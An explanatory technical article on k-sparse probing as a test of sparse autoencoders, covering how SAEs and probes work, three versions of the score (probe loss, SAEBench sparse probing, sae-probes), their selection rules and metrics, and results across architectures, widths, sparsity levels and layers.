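# K-sparse probing as a test of sparse autoencoders

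## Sparse autoencoders, probes and the idea of the test

K-sparse probing evaluates sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the networks that interpretability researchers use to break a language model's internal state into parts that a person might understand. The tester takes text that people have labelled for some concept, such as whether a passage is in French, and finds the few parts that respond most differently depending on whether the concept is present. A simple classifier is then used to predict the label from those parts alone. K is the number of parts the classifier may use, often one or five.

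### From activations to latents

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token internally as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a vector that passes through the whole network, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Most of the SAEs discussed below take the residual stream as input, usually at a single layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much of the testing, the residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token.

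Taken one at a time, those numbers mean little. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction in the vector space instead of a number of its own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

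where $x$ is the activation vector, the $f_j$ are feature directions and the $a_j$ are their strengths. There are far more directions than dimensions, but for any one token nearly all the strengths are zero. Anyone who knew the directions could describe an activation as a short list of features. An SAE is an attempt to find them from the activations alone.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. The output is a much longer vector $z$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and a latent is active when it is above zero. Each latent has its own direction, and the decoder rebuilds the activation by scaling each direction by the latent's value and adding the results.

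$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The directions are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Together they form the SAE's dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Training adjusts both halves so as to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' values, and it pushes most of them to zero. Training uses no labels.

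The usual measure of this sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. The penalty in the loss is an imperfect proxy for L0 because it also shrinks the latents that stay active. For this reason Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest latents and zeroes the rest. This k is unrelated to the k in k-sparse probing. Their largest dictionary, trained on activations from GPT-4, had 16 million latents. The SAEs that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained for *SAEBench*, their suite of SAE tests, have more typical widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. Their L0 ranges from 20 to 1,000, although most work stays between 20 and 200. At a width of 65,000 and an L0 of 80, about 99.9% of the latents are zero on a typical token.

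### Why a dictionary is hard to grade

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, takes the quality of an SAE to mean how closely its latent directions align with meaningful features, and points out that this can't be measured directly because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Researchers can directly measure the two quantities in the training loss, which are how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations and how few latents it uses.

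An SAE can have perfect reconstruction and sparsity and still explain nothing. Suppose an SAE is so wide that it has a separate latent for every activation vector the model could produce, with that vector as the latent's direction. Exactly one latent is active on each token, so L0 is 1, and the reconstruction has no error. But this dictionary is a lookup table. No two different activations share a latent, so the latents do not group together French passages or passages about football. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both use this limiting case to argue that a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity is not the goal in itself.

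Korznikov and colleagues tested whether this problem also arises in dictionaries of finite width. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct width and L0. In the more realistic of their two settings, where some features are common and most are rare, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The reconstructions missed about 29% of the variance, so the experiment does not show what happens when the fit is close, but it does suggest that a respectable reconstruction score is weak evidence that the latents are the right ones.

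Researchers have therefore turned to indirect measures. In one common approach, a second language model describes what makes a latent active, and researchers check whether the description predicts when the latent is active on new text. K-sparse probing instead starts with a concept that people have already labelled and tests whether a probe can detect it using only a few of the dictionary's latents.

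### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied it layer by layer to image networks and compared probes to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without affecting what they measure.

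The standard probe is a logistic regression. It gives every input number a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and an offset, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that passages with the label get high probabilities and passages without it get low ones. The score comes from passages left out of training. A dense probe may use every dimension of the residual stream, which in Gemma-2-2B means 2,304 weights.

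A good score on such a probe shows that a weighted sum can read the information, which is a stronger finding than that the information is present. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion beside the raw computer code of the image file. The code holds at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would help someone who needed to escape the lion. Researchers keep probes simple because a large enough classifier could work out the answer from information that a weighted sum could not read, and its success would then reflect the classifier more than the model. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes this worry as the probe learning the task.

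Even simple probes have two weaknesses. First, their scores mean little without a baseline, because random transformations can make information easier to read. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained digit-recognition network, the error fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights. Second, a probe finds a correlation, so it can detect a property in the activations even if the model never uses that property. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of the method.

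### Restricting the probe to a few neurons

A dense probe tells a researcher that a layer carries a concept but says little about where in the layer it sits. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, wanted the location, and to get it they limited the probe to k inputs. This is where the method begins, although its first targets were not SAEs. They probed neurons, by which they meant the individual values inside a transformer layer just after its nonlinear step. That step acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect single neurons to mean something. The residual stream offers no such reason. (SAE latents do, since the encoder's ReLU also acts on each one separately.)

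A layer has thousands of neurons, so trying every possible group of k is infeasible. Gurnee and colleagues compared several faster ways to choose the neurons. The simplest ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples, keeps the top k and fits a new logistic regression on them. The researchers used k-sparse probes for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

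A single neuron was enough to detect some concepts. One neuron was active on French text and almost nowhere else, and another responded to the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in other languages that use the same keyword. The experiments also tested whether the models relied on such neurons by forcing their activations to zero. Removing a single neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest, so a neuron can detect a concept very well even when the model barely depends on it.

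Other concepts required a group of neurons. For the phrase "social security", Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed, because the unrelated phrases that activated one neuron did not activate the others. They interpreted this as superposition in a real language model. But they cautioned that when one neuron classifies a concept badly and several classify it well, the concept may be in superposition or it may be a compound of simpler ones. A model could represent living female footballers through separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. A one-neuron probe would then do badly even though each neuron had a single meaning.

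Some concepts were not concentrated in a few neurons. On a dataset of true and false factual statements, probes that used few neurons performed poorly, and accuracy kept rising until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% on the best layer. The authors suspected that even this probe had detected something like how improbable the completion was under the model, rather than whether the statement was false.

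High scores could also mislead. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.95, but paper titles made up less than half of the tokens on which it was active. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly drawn negative examples to lower the score. How much a score can show therefore depends on the choice of negative examples. If every negative example for "politician" is a random word, a neuron that responds to people in general will look like a politician neuron.

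### From neurons to latents

Gurnee and colleagues expected that labelled text datasets would one day help evaluate methods that find features without labels. Gao and colleagues used them this way a year later, replacing neurons with SAE latents and limiting the probe to one latent at a time. They credited the earlier paper for the approach. Karvonen and colleagues then included a version with k latents in SAEBench.

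The SAE is trained without the concept labels. A probe on one latent fits only a weight and an offset, so it can't combine information spread across several latents. If it still classifies the concept well, the SAE must already have captured that concept in a single latent. The same reasoning applies, more loosely, to probes on two or five latents.

This argument is reasonable but has two weaknesses. The tester uses the labels to choose the latents, and a wide dictionary has tens of thousands of candidates, so a good score may be partly due to the search. The argument also depends on the labelled concept being one the dictionary ought to contain. Gao and colleagues call this a major limitation because it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A dictionary that divides text differently from the dataset will score badly even if its divisions are faithful to the model.

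People have used the score to answer three questions: whether the information is present, whether it is concentrated, and whether the SAE is useful for classification. Much of the disagreement over SAEs comes from confusing these questions. Suppose a dense probe recognises French 95% of the time. In one dictionary the best single latent reaches 93%, while in another it reaches only 70%, and matching the dense probe takes a hundred latents. The information is present in both dictionaries but concentrated only in the first, and neither gives a better French detector than the dense probe.

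K-sparse probing was built to measure how concentrated a concept is. It is the wrong test for whether the concept is present, because a low score at small k may only mean that the concept is spread out, as with the true and false statements. A dense probe on the residual stream is a more natural check for presence, since an SAE computes its latents from the activation and they cannot contain anything about the model's input that the activation lacks. A k-sparse score has to be compared with the score of a probe on the same number of other features, such as k raw dimensions of the residual stream, and with the score of a probe that can use all the features.

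An SAE's usefulness for a task depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Someone who only wants to detect French has no reason to limit a probe to one latent, or to train an SAE at all, unless doing so improves accuracy, requires fewer labels or works better on unfamiliar text. Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing as "diagnostic in nature" and distinguish it from the tests in their suite that they consider practically relevant.

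## How the score is computed

K-sparse probing of SAEs has three main versions, and their scores are hardly comparable. Gao and colleagues published the earliest in 2024 and called it probe loss. Karvonen and colleagues built another, SAEBench sparse probing, for their SAEBench suite. The suite later gained the third, a variant called sae-probes that runs on more datasets. The versions differ in how they pick the latents, which tokens they use and what they report.

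### Probe loss

Gao and colleagues collected 61 datasets, each with a yes-or-no label for a feature that they thought a good SAE should find, such as the sentiment of a text or its language. For each dataset they fitted a separate logistic regression to every latent in the dictionary and recorded the lowest loss that any latent achieved:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log\sigma(w z_i+b)+(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(w z_i+b)\big)\big]$$

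$y$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, $\sigma$ is the function that converts the total into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. The quantity is the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. A probe that is always certain and right gets 0, and one that always answers 50% gets $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Lower values are better, unlike in both SAEBench tests.

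Gao and colleagues fitted each regression with the Newton-Raphson method, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to step towards its minimum. They say the metric takes little compute, although the number of fits grows with the dictionary. An SAE with 16 million latents would need almost a billion fits for 61 datasets. A wider dictionary also has more chances to reach a low loss, because the formula takes the minimum over all latents.

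In the formula, $z_i$ is the latent's value before the TopK or ReLU step sets most latents to zero. This value is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream plus an offset, and it varies from text to text even when the latent ends up inactive. Because the probe can use that variation, probe loss measures whether the encoder has learned a direction that separates the two labels. In principle, a latent could get a good probe loss without ever being active on a positive example. Both SAEBench tests instead use the encoder's final values, including zeros, which are closer to what a person sees when inspecting a latent.

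### SAEBench sparse probing

The tasks in SAEBench sparse probing come from five collections of text:

- Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies with the person's profession as the label
- Amazon Reviews, with labels for the product category and for the sentiment of the review
- Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, with the language as the label
- GitHub, a set of code files with the programming language as the label
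- AG News, a set of news articles with the topic as the label

Karvonen and colleagues take up to five classes at a time from a collection and make a yes-or-no task out of each class. If the classes were French, German and Italian, one task would be to tell French from the other two. There are 35 tasks in total, each with 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts.

The negative examples are the same kind of text as the positives, so a latent that is active on every biography gets no credit for detecting surgeons. But a latent that responds to medicine in general could still be mistaken for a surgeon latent if the set contained no other medical profession.

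For a given SAE and a given k, the test runs as follows.

1. Cut each text to 128 tokens, run the language model on it and pass every token's activation through the SAE's encoder. Leave out the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text or fill up unused space.
2. Average each latent over the remaining tokens. Every text is now a single vector with one number per latent.
3. On the training texts, compare each latent's average on positive texts with its average on negative texts, and keep the k latents with the largest difference.
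4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from those k numbers.
5. Apply it to the test texts and record the accuracy, the share of texts it classifies correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues leave out the special tokens because some SAEs were not trained on them, including those in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. For code files, they also drop the first 150 characters, or about 50 tokens, which they call a crude attempt to skip licence headers. These headers are usually in plain English, whatever programming language the file uses.

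The test is run with k set to 1, 2 and 5, with the emphasis on 1. The test needs only the SAE and stored activations, so the language model does not have to run again for each new SAE.

An accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how well guessing would do, which depends on the mix of positive and negative texts. The test sets are very probably balanced, with as many positives as negatives, so guessing gets 50%. Karvonen and colleagues say only that they drew the classes so that positives make up at least 20%. In a test set with exactly 20% positives, a probe that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. Yet Chanin measured an average accuracy of only 72.2% with one latent, on a Gemma Scope SAE about 65,000 latents wide. A logistic regression should rarely do worse than a constant answer, since it can produce one by setting its weight to zero. If the test sets are balanced,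 the 20% limit describes the pool of texts before balancing.

### The sae-probes variant

The sae-probes test grew out of a study with a different purpose. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets to test whether classifiers that use SAE latents could beat ordinary probes. The labels are more varied than in SAEBench sparse probing, and include whether a tweet expresses happiness, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether a place is in Manhattan. The researchers expected some datasets to be difficult, such as those on whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page and whether one statement logically follows from another. The texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and longer ones are cut off at the beginning.

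*SAE Probes Benchmark* is a software package that turns the study's code into a benchmark for any SAE that SAELens, an open-source SAE library, can load. SAEBench now offers this package, sae-probes, as a separate evaluation alongside the original test. According to *SAE Bench*, the suite's package documentation, sae-probes takes about 5 minutes per SAE after 25 minutes of setup on one consumer graphics card, while the original test takes 3 minutes after 15 minutes of setup.

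In its standard setting the procedure has four steps.

1. Run the language model on each text, take the activation at the last token only and pass it through the SAE's encoder.
2. On up to 1,024 training texts, with positives and negatives in equal numbers, rank the latents by the absolute difference between their averages on the two groups. Keep the top k.
3. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which charges the probe for the size of its weights. Try several strengths of penalty and choose one by cross-validation, that is, by testing each strength on parts of the training data that the fit did not use.
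4. Score the chosen probe on separate test texts. Every dataset has at least 100 of them, and the average is 1,945.

In the study, the probe reads the last token. The benchmark presumably does the same, since the package reuses the study's code and its documentation does not mention pooling over tokens. The study reported only AUC, which measures how well the probe ranks positives above negatives, while the benchmark also reports accuracy and F1.

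sae-probes has 113 tasks, about three times as many as the 35 in the original test. Chanin describes the larger number of datasets as a main advantage of sae-probes but compares 113 with 5, which is the number of text collections in the original test. Each collection supplies several tasks. Some of the 113 probably share a source too, since dataset names such as "nyc_borough_Manhattan" and "athlete_sport_basketball" suggest sister datasets for other boroughs and other sports.

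| | Probe loss | SAEBench sparse probing | sae-probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 61 datasets | 35 one-versus-rest tasks from five collections | 113 datasets |
| What the probe reads | One latent, before the TopK or ReLU step | Latents averaged over up to 128 tokens | Latents at the last token |
| How the test picks latents | Fits a probe to every latent and keeps the best | Largest difference in means | Largest absolute difference in means |
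| k | 1 | 1, 2 and 5 | Set by the user; 1 and 16 in the package's example |
| Classifier | Logistic regression | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with an L1 penalty, strength chosen by cross-validation |
| Result | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Accuracy | Accuracy, F1 and AUC |
| Value for guessing, with balanced classes | 0.69 | 50% | 50% accuracy, 0.5 AUC |

### Mean-difference selection

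Both SAEBench tests choose latents by comparing means. Kantamneni and colleagues define the rule with a formula. In simpler notation, if $m_i^{+}$ is the average value of latent $i$ on the positive training texts and $m_i^{-}$ its average on the negative ones, the latent's score is

$$\Delta_i=\lvert m_i^{+}-m_i^{-}\rvert$$

and the probe gets the k latents with the highest $\Delta_i$. Because of the absolute value, a latent that is more active on negatives than on positives can also qualify, and the probe then gives it a negative weight. Karvonen and colleagues chose this kind of rule for its speed and simplicity, and because Gurnee and colleagues had found it about as good as more complex methods. That comparison was on neurons, however.

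An invented example with three latents shows what the rule rewards.

| Latent | Average on positives | Average on negatives | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| B | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 3 |

The rule takes A at k = 1, and both A and B at k = 2. But a person looking for the concept would probably want C. Latents cannot be negative, so C's average of zero on the negative texts means that it was active only on positive ones. B is active on both kinds of text and only a little stronger on positives.

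The loss in accuracy depends on how widely the values spread around their averages, which the rule ignores. Suppose that C has the value 1 on 90% of positive texts and 0 on everything else. A probe that answers "yes" whenever C is active then gets 90% of positives and all the negatives right, for an accuracy of 95% on balanced data. Suppose also that B's values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. The two curves overlap so much that the best possible cut-off gets only about 60% of texts right. The rule would still give the second place to B. If it divided each difference by the latent's spread, C would rank far ahead of B.

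Part of the problem is that a latent's scale is partly a matter of convention. In an SAE with a ReLU encoder, multiplying a latent's encoder weights and offset by ten and dividing its decoder direction by ten would make the latent's values and its $\Delta_i$ ten times larger without changing the SAE's reconstructions. Training code for standard SAEs usually prevents this by holding every decoder direction at length 1. A latent's value is then the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction, so a large $\Delta_i$ means that the latent's contribution changes a lot between positive and negative texts. This is a sensible criterion, but the latents that contribute most do not necessarily classify best.

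Because the rule scores each latent separately, it also ignores overlap between latents. If the dictionary contained a fourth latent that was active on the same texts as A with slightly smaller values, that latent would be selected second at k = 2 but add almost no new information. Searching for the best pair would select A and C, but a dictionary of 65,000 latents has about two billion pairs. Probe loss avoids the bias towards large values by fitting a probe to every latent and comparing the results, but this takes one regression per latent and still evaluates latents one at a time.

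Latents that match the training labels by chance do little to inflate the score, because both SAEBench tests compute the final score on texts that were not used to select latents. Holding out these texts does not protect against a latent that tracks something else correlated with the label across the whole dataset, such as a phrase typical of biographies of one profession.

### The size of k

With k = 1, the test checks whether the dictionary has a single latent for the concept. Karvonen and colleagues regard this as the ideal case for interpreting the model, since one concept then corresponds to one latent. They also use k = 2 and k = 5 because a model may spread a concept over several latents.

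Raising k helps most when no single latent covers the concept. In feature splitting, an SAE divides one concept among several narrower latents. If a dictionary had separate latents for French speeches about farming, French speeches about trade and so on, any one of them would miss most of the French texts, but five together might catch nearly all. A large gain from k = 1 to k = 5 therefore hints at splitting. It can equally mean that the label combines simpler concepts, as the label for living female footballers did in the earlier work on neurons.

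The two SAEBench tests respond quite differently to k. On the Gemma Scope SAE mentioned above, Chanin measured these average accuracies:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench sparse probing | 72.2% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| sae-probes | 76.3% | 78.0% | 80.0% |

Between k = 1 and k = 5, the SAE's accuracy rises by 13 percentage points on the original test and by less than 4 on sae-probes. The SAE scores higher on sae-probes at k = 1 but higher on the original test at k = 5. An accuracy of 80% could therefore be strong or weak, depending on the test and the value of k. In their own study, Kantamneni and colleagues used many more latents, with 16 for probes meant to be easy to interpret and 128 for probes meant to perform well.

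### Averaging or the last token

An SAE produces a separate set of latents for each token, but the labels in these datasets apply to whole texts. The tester therefore has to reduce the many sets to one per text, and the two SAEBench tests do this differently.

Averaging favours latents that are active throughout a text. A latent with the value 0.5 on each of 120 tokens averages 0.5, while one with the value 12 on a single token and zero on the other 119 averages 0.1. Averaging therefore suits labels such as the language of a text, which shows in almost every word, better than labels that depend on one word. A latent for the word "surgeon" might detect surgeons' biographies very well with an average of only 0.1, provided that it stayed at zero on all other biographies. The probe could use such small values, but mean-difference selection would probably choose a latent with larger values instead.

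The average is also much less sparse than the latents of any one token. If 80 latents are active on each token (an L0 of 80), up to 10,240 different latents can be above zero in the average of 128 tokens. The actual number is lower because many latents recur within a text, but the probe still has far more than 80 active latents to choose from.

Reading only the last token is a harder test for the language model than averaging over all tokens, because the model must have inferred the property from earlier tokens and carried it to the end of the text. The SAE must also represent the property there. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the last token because the model has by then processed all the information needed, and because most other probing studies use it. If a biography mentions surgery in its first sentence and ends on the person's hobbies, the average still includes the latents from the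 first sentence, while the last token contains only the information about the profession that the model has carried forward.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried taking each latent's maximum over the text and found that averaging gave slightly higher accuracy. In a blog post on the project behind sae-probes, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels reported that their SAE probes did better with either kind of pooling than with the last token alone. Some of the difference in scores between the two SAEBench tests may therefore come from the choice of tokens rather than datasets.

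### Regularization

A logistic regression with many inputs can fit accidents of its training texts. An L1 penalty discourages this by adding a term to the loss that grows with the absolute size of the weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}=\text{cross-entropy}+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{k}|w_i|$$

A large $\alpha$ drives some weights to exactly zero, so the probe may use fewer than k latents. If $\alpha$ is too large, the probe leaves out useful latents, and if it is too small, the penalty has no effect. The best value depends on the dataset and the scale of the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten values on each dataset and kept the one with the highest AUC in cross-validation. According to Chanin, this step makes the results less sensitive to how the tester trains the probe.

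The penalty has little effect at k = 1. It shrinks the only weight, which makes the probabilities less extreme and can shift the cut-off slightly, but it doesn't change how the probe ranks texts by their probability of being positive. The penalty matters more at k = 16 or 128, where the selection rule has picked some latents that overlap or add nothing.

### Accuracy, F1, AUC and cross-entropy

Accuracy is the share of texts for which the probe's predicted probability falls on the correct side of 50%. It is easy to understand, but it depends on the mix of positives and negatives. For example, a probe that always answers "no" scores 80% if 80% of the texts are negative.

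F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts the probe labels positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of positive texts that the probe finds. F1 equals twice their product divided by their sum. It does not count the negatives that the probe correctly rejects. On balanced data, a probe that labels every text positive therefore gets a misleadingly high F1 of 0.67, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

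AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly drawn positive text a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 regardless of the mix of classes. With a single latent, the probe's output either rises or falls with the latent's value, so the probe ranks the texts in the latent's order or its reverse. AUC at k = 1 therefore depends on the latent and hardly at all on how well the tester fitted the probe.

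Applied to the invented latents B and C from the selection example, with balanced classes and the spreads assumed there, the four measures give these values:

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.66 | 0.17 |

C is far ahead on all four measures, so the choice of measure hardly matters for latents this different. It matters more when latents are close in quality. Cross-entropy depends on how confident the probe was, and a few confident mistakes can outweigh a small advantage in accuracy. Accuracy and F1 depend only on which side of the cut-off each text falls. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it can be high for a probe that ranks texts well but has its cut-off in the wrong place.

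None of the four measures penalises a latent simply for being active on negative texts. Chanin points out that the probe can learn its own threshold for a latent. Latent A in the example averages 0.2 on negative texts, and if its values there are always small, a cut-off at 1.0 excludes them all. A person reading the texts that activate A would still come across the negative ones.

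## Scores across dictionary architectures, widths and sparsity levels

Gao and colleagues made the first broad comparison of dictionaries by this kind of score. They trained SAEs of many widths and L0 values on one layer of GPT-2 small and computed the probe loss for each. Wider dictionaries generally had lower loss. Raising L0 also lowered the loss at first, but it was higher again at an L0 of 512.

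The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so an SAE that can use 512 latents on every token is only weakly constrained by sparsity. In a dictionary of 2,048 latents, an L0 of 512 means the average latent is active on a quarter of tokens. Gao and colleagues report that their other trends also stopped holding once L0 approached the dimension of the residual stream.

TopK dictionaries generally had a lower probe loss than ReLU dictionaries. On GPT-4, the probe loss kept falling during SAE training, even though that training uses no labels. This is some evidence that the probe loss reflects a real property of the dictionary.

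Part of the benefit of width may come from the metric, since a wider dictionary has more chances to reach a low probe loss. Gao and colleagues also called their metric "quite noisy" despite its 61 datasets. Karvonen and colleagues quote this remark when they describe a similar problem with their own scores.

### Seven architectures in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues compared far more designs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that their suite has 252 SAEs, one for every combination of seven architectures, three widths, six sparsity levels and two language models. The models are Gemma-2-2B, at layer 12 of 26, and Pythia-160M, at layer 8. All the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

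The architectures differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents:

- ReLU is the standard design, with a penalty on the sum of the latents' values.
- P-anneal starts from a similar penalty and gradually changes its form during training, so that it comes closer to counting the active latents.
- Gated uses one part of the encoder to determine which latents are active and another to set their values.
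- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and zeroes any value below it.
- TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each token.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.
- Matryoshka BatchTopK applies the BatchTopK rule to a dictionary with nested parts, and trains each part to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it.

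Karvonen and colleagues aimed for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Only the three TopK designs let the trainer set L0 directly. In the other four, L0 depends on the strength of a penalty and could miss the target, so a comparison "at the same L0" is often between dictionaries with slightly different L0 values.

On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents, Matryoshka dictionaries had the best sparse probing scores when L0 was between about 40 and 200. On the SAEBench project page, the same researchers call Matryoshka only "near best" on this test, so the lead can't have been large. The lead often disappeared at an L0 above 200. The best scores overall at k = 1 came from ReLU dictionaries with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, which is denser than most researchers would choose.

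Because the probe can set its own cut-off, the test is lenient towards dense dictionaries. But the other architectures would have had the same advantage at a similar L0, so this leniency does not explain why ReLU scored higher than they did.

Karvonen and colleagues plotted the scores by architecture instead of listing them. They describe the scores as falling in a narrow range, with little difference between architectures, widths or sparsity levels. The result for Matryoshka is therefore modest, and the test gives little basis for ranking the other six designs.

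### Why a moderate L0 might do best

Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse probing scores were sometimes highest at a moderate L0. Gao and colleagues had found a similar rise and fall using a different version of the score and a different language model. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) offers a possible explanation based on artificial data.

The experiments used toy models in which the true features, and the number active at once, were known. In one, an average of 11 features were active on each example. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, the SAE mixed features that tended to occur together in every latent. With an L0 of 18, it also mixed features, but many latents remained correct.

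Suppose texts about surgeons often mention hospitals. An SAE with too few active latents could merge the surgeon and hospital features into one latent. That latent would also activate on hospital texts unrelated to surgeons, so a one-latent probe for surgeons would produce more false positives. If language models behave like the toy models, probing scores should therefore peak near the right L0 and fall faster below it than above it.

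This account fits the rise and fall in the real scores, but other explanations would too. Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, and it may differ between layers. Karvonen and colleagues found that the best L0 for sparse probing varied considerably from layer to layer.

### Layer, training length and language model

Karvonen and colleagues compared layers using Gemma Scope, which includes dictionaries with 16,000 to 1 million latents at several depths. They tested layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. In both models, sparse probing scores were higher at later layers.

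SAEs on later layers can score higher without being better SAEs. A language model may need several layers to represent the fact that a text is a product review or that its subject is an architect, so a probe on the residual stream may also improve in later layers. A fair test of the SAEs would have to compare each score with that of a dense probe on the same layer.

The effect of width also depends on the layer. In their first release, in December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that wider dictionaries were strictly worse at sparse probing in early layers of Gemma-2-2B, such as layer 5. They found mixed results at layer 19, which they suggested might reflect the more abstract features of later layers. Many of the newer comparisons use only layer 12, so their findings on width may not carry over to other layers.

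More training helps, but most of the gain seems to come early. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated TopK and ReLU dictionaries with 16,000 latents at six points between 0 and 500 million training tokens. Many metrics in their suite reached most of their final level by 50 million tokens and then improved slowly. Chanin trained four dictionaries with about 33,000 latents on 1.5 billion tokens, and all four kept improving on both SAEBench probing tests throughout training.

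Training length also complicates the comparison of widths. Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-2 small, the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as its width to the power 0.6. By this rule, a dictionary with 65,000 latents needs about 2.3 times as many tokens as one with 16,000. Karvonen and colleagues trained both sizes on the same number of tokens, so their wider dictionaries were probably further from convergence.

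Chanin measured four public SAEs, which allows a rough comparison across language models. Two are Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and the others are on layer 6 of GPT-2 small and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. Each score is the average accuracy over five evaluations.

| Language model and SAE width | SAEBench sparse probing, k = 1 | SAEBench sparse probing, k = 5 | sae-probes, k = 1 | sae-probes, k = 5 |
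|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 | 70.0% | 82.2% | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 | 75.6% | 87.1% | 76.3% | 80.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 | 72.2% | 85.2% | 76.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 | 78.2% | 86.9% | 74.2% | 78.5% |

The SAE for GPT-2 small, by far the smallest of these models, has the lowest score in every column. Among the other models, scores do not consistently rise with model size. The Llama SAE scores higher than both Gemma SAEs on SAEBench sparse probing at k = 1 but lower than both on sae-probes. The SAEs also differ in training and layer depth, so the table cannot isolate the effect of model size.

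Karvonen and colleagues trained the same seven architectures on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, which allows a cleaner comparison between models. The patterns in the sparse probing scores differed substantially. They attribute this to the smaller model, Pythia-160M, which probably has weaker representations of the professions and other concepts in the tests. If a model barely represents a concept, even a very good dictionary can't have a clean latent for it, so they based their main conclusions on Gemma-2-2B. The difference between the models also means that an architecture's lead on one model is weak evidence that it will lead on another.

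### Width and L0 in the Gemma Scope dictionaries

The two Gemma SAEs in the table seem to offer a direct test of width. On SAEBench sparse probing, the wider SAE scores 3.4 percentage points lower at k = 1 and 1.9 points lower at k = 5. At k = 2, the scores are 80.4% and 77.3%, a gap of 3.1 points. For the narrower SAE, Karvonen and colleagues published scores of 76.0% at k = 1 and 87.8% at k = 5, both within a point of Chanin's averages. The gap at k = 1 is larger than the variation Chanin saw between repeated evaluations.

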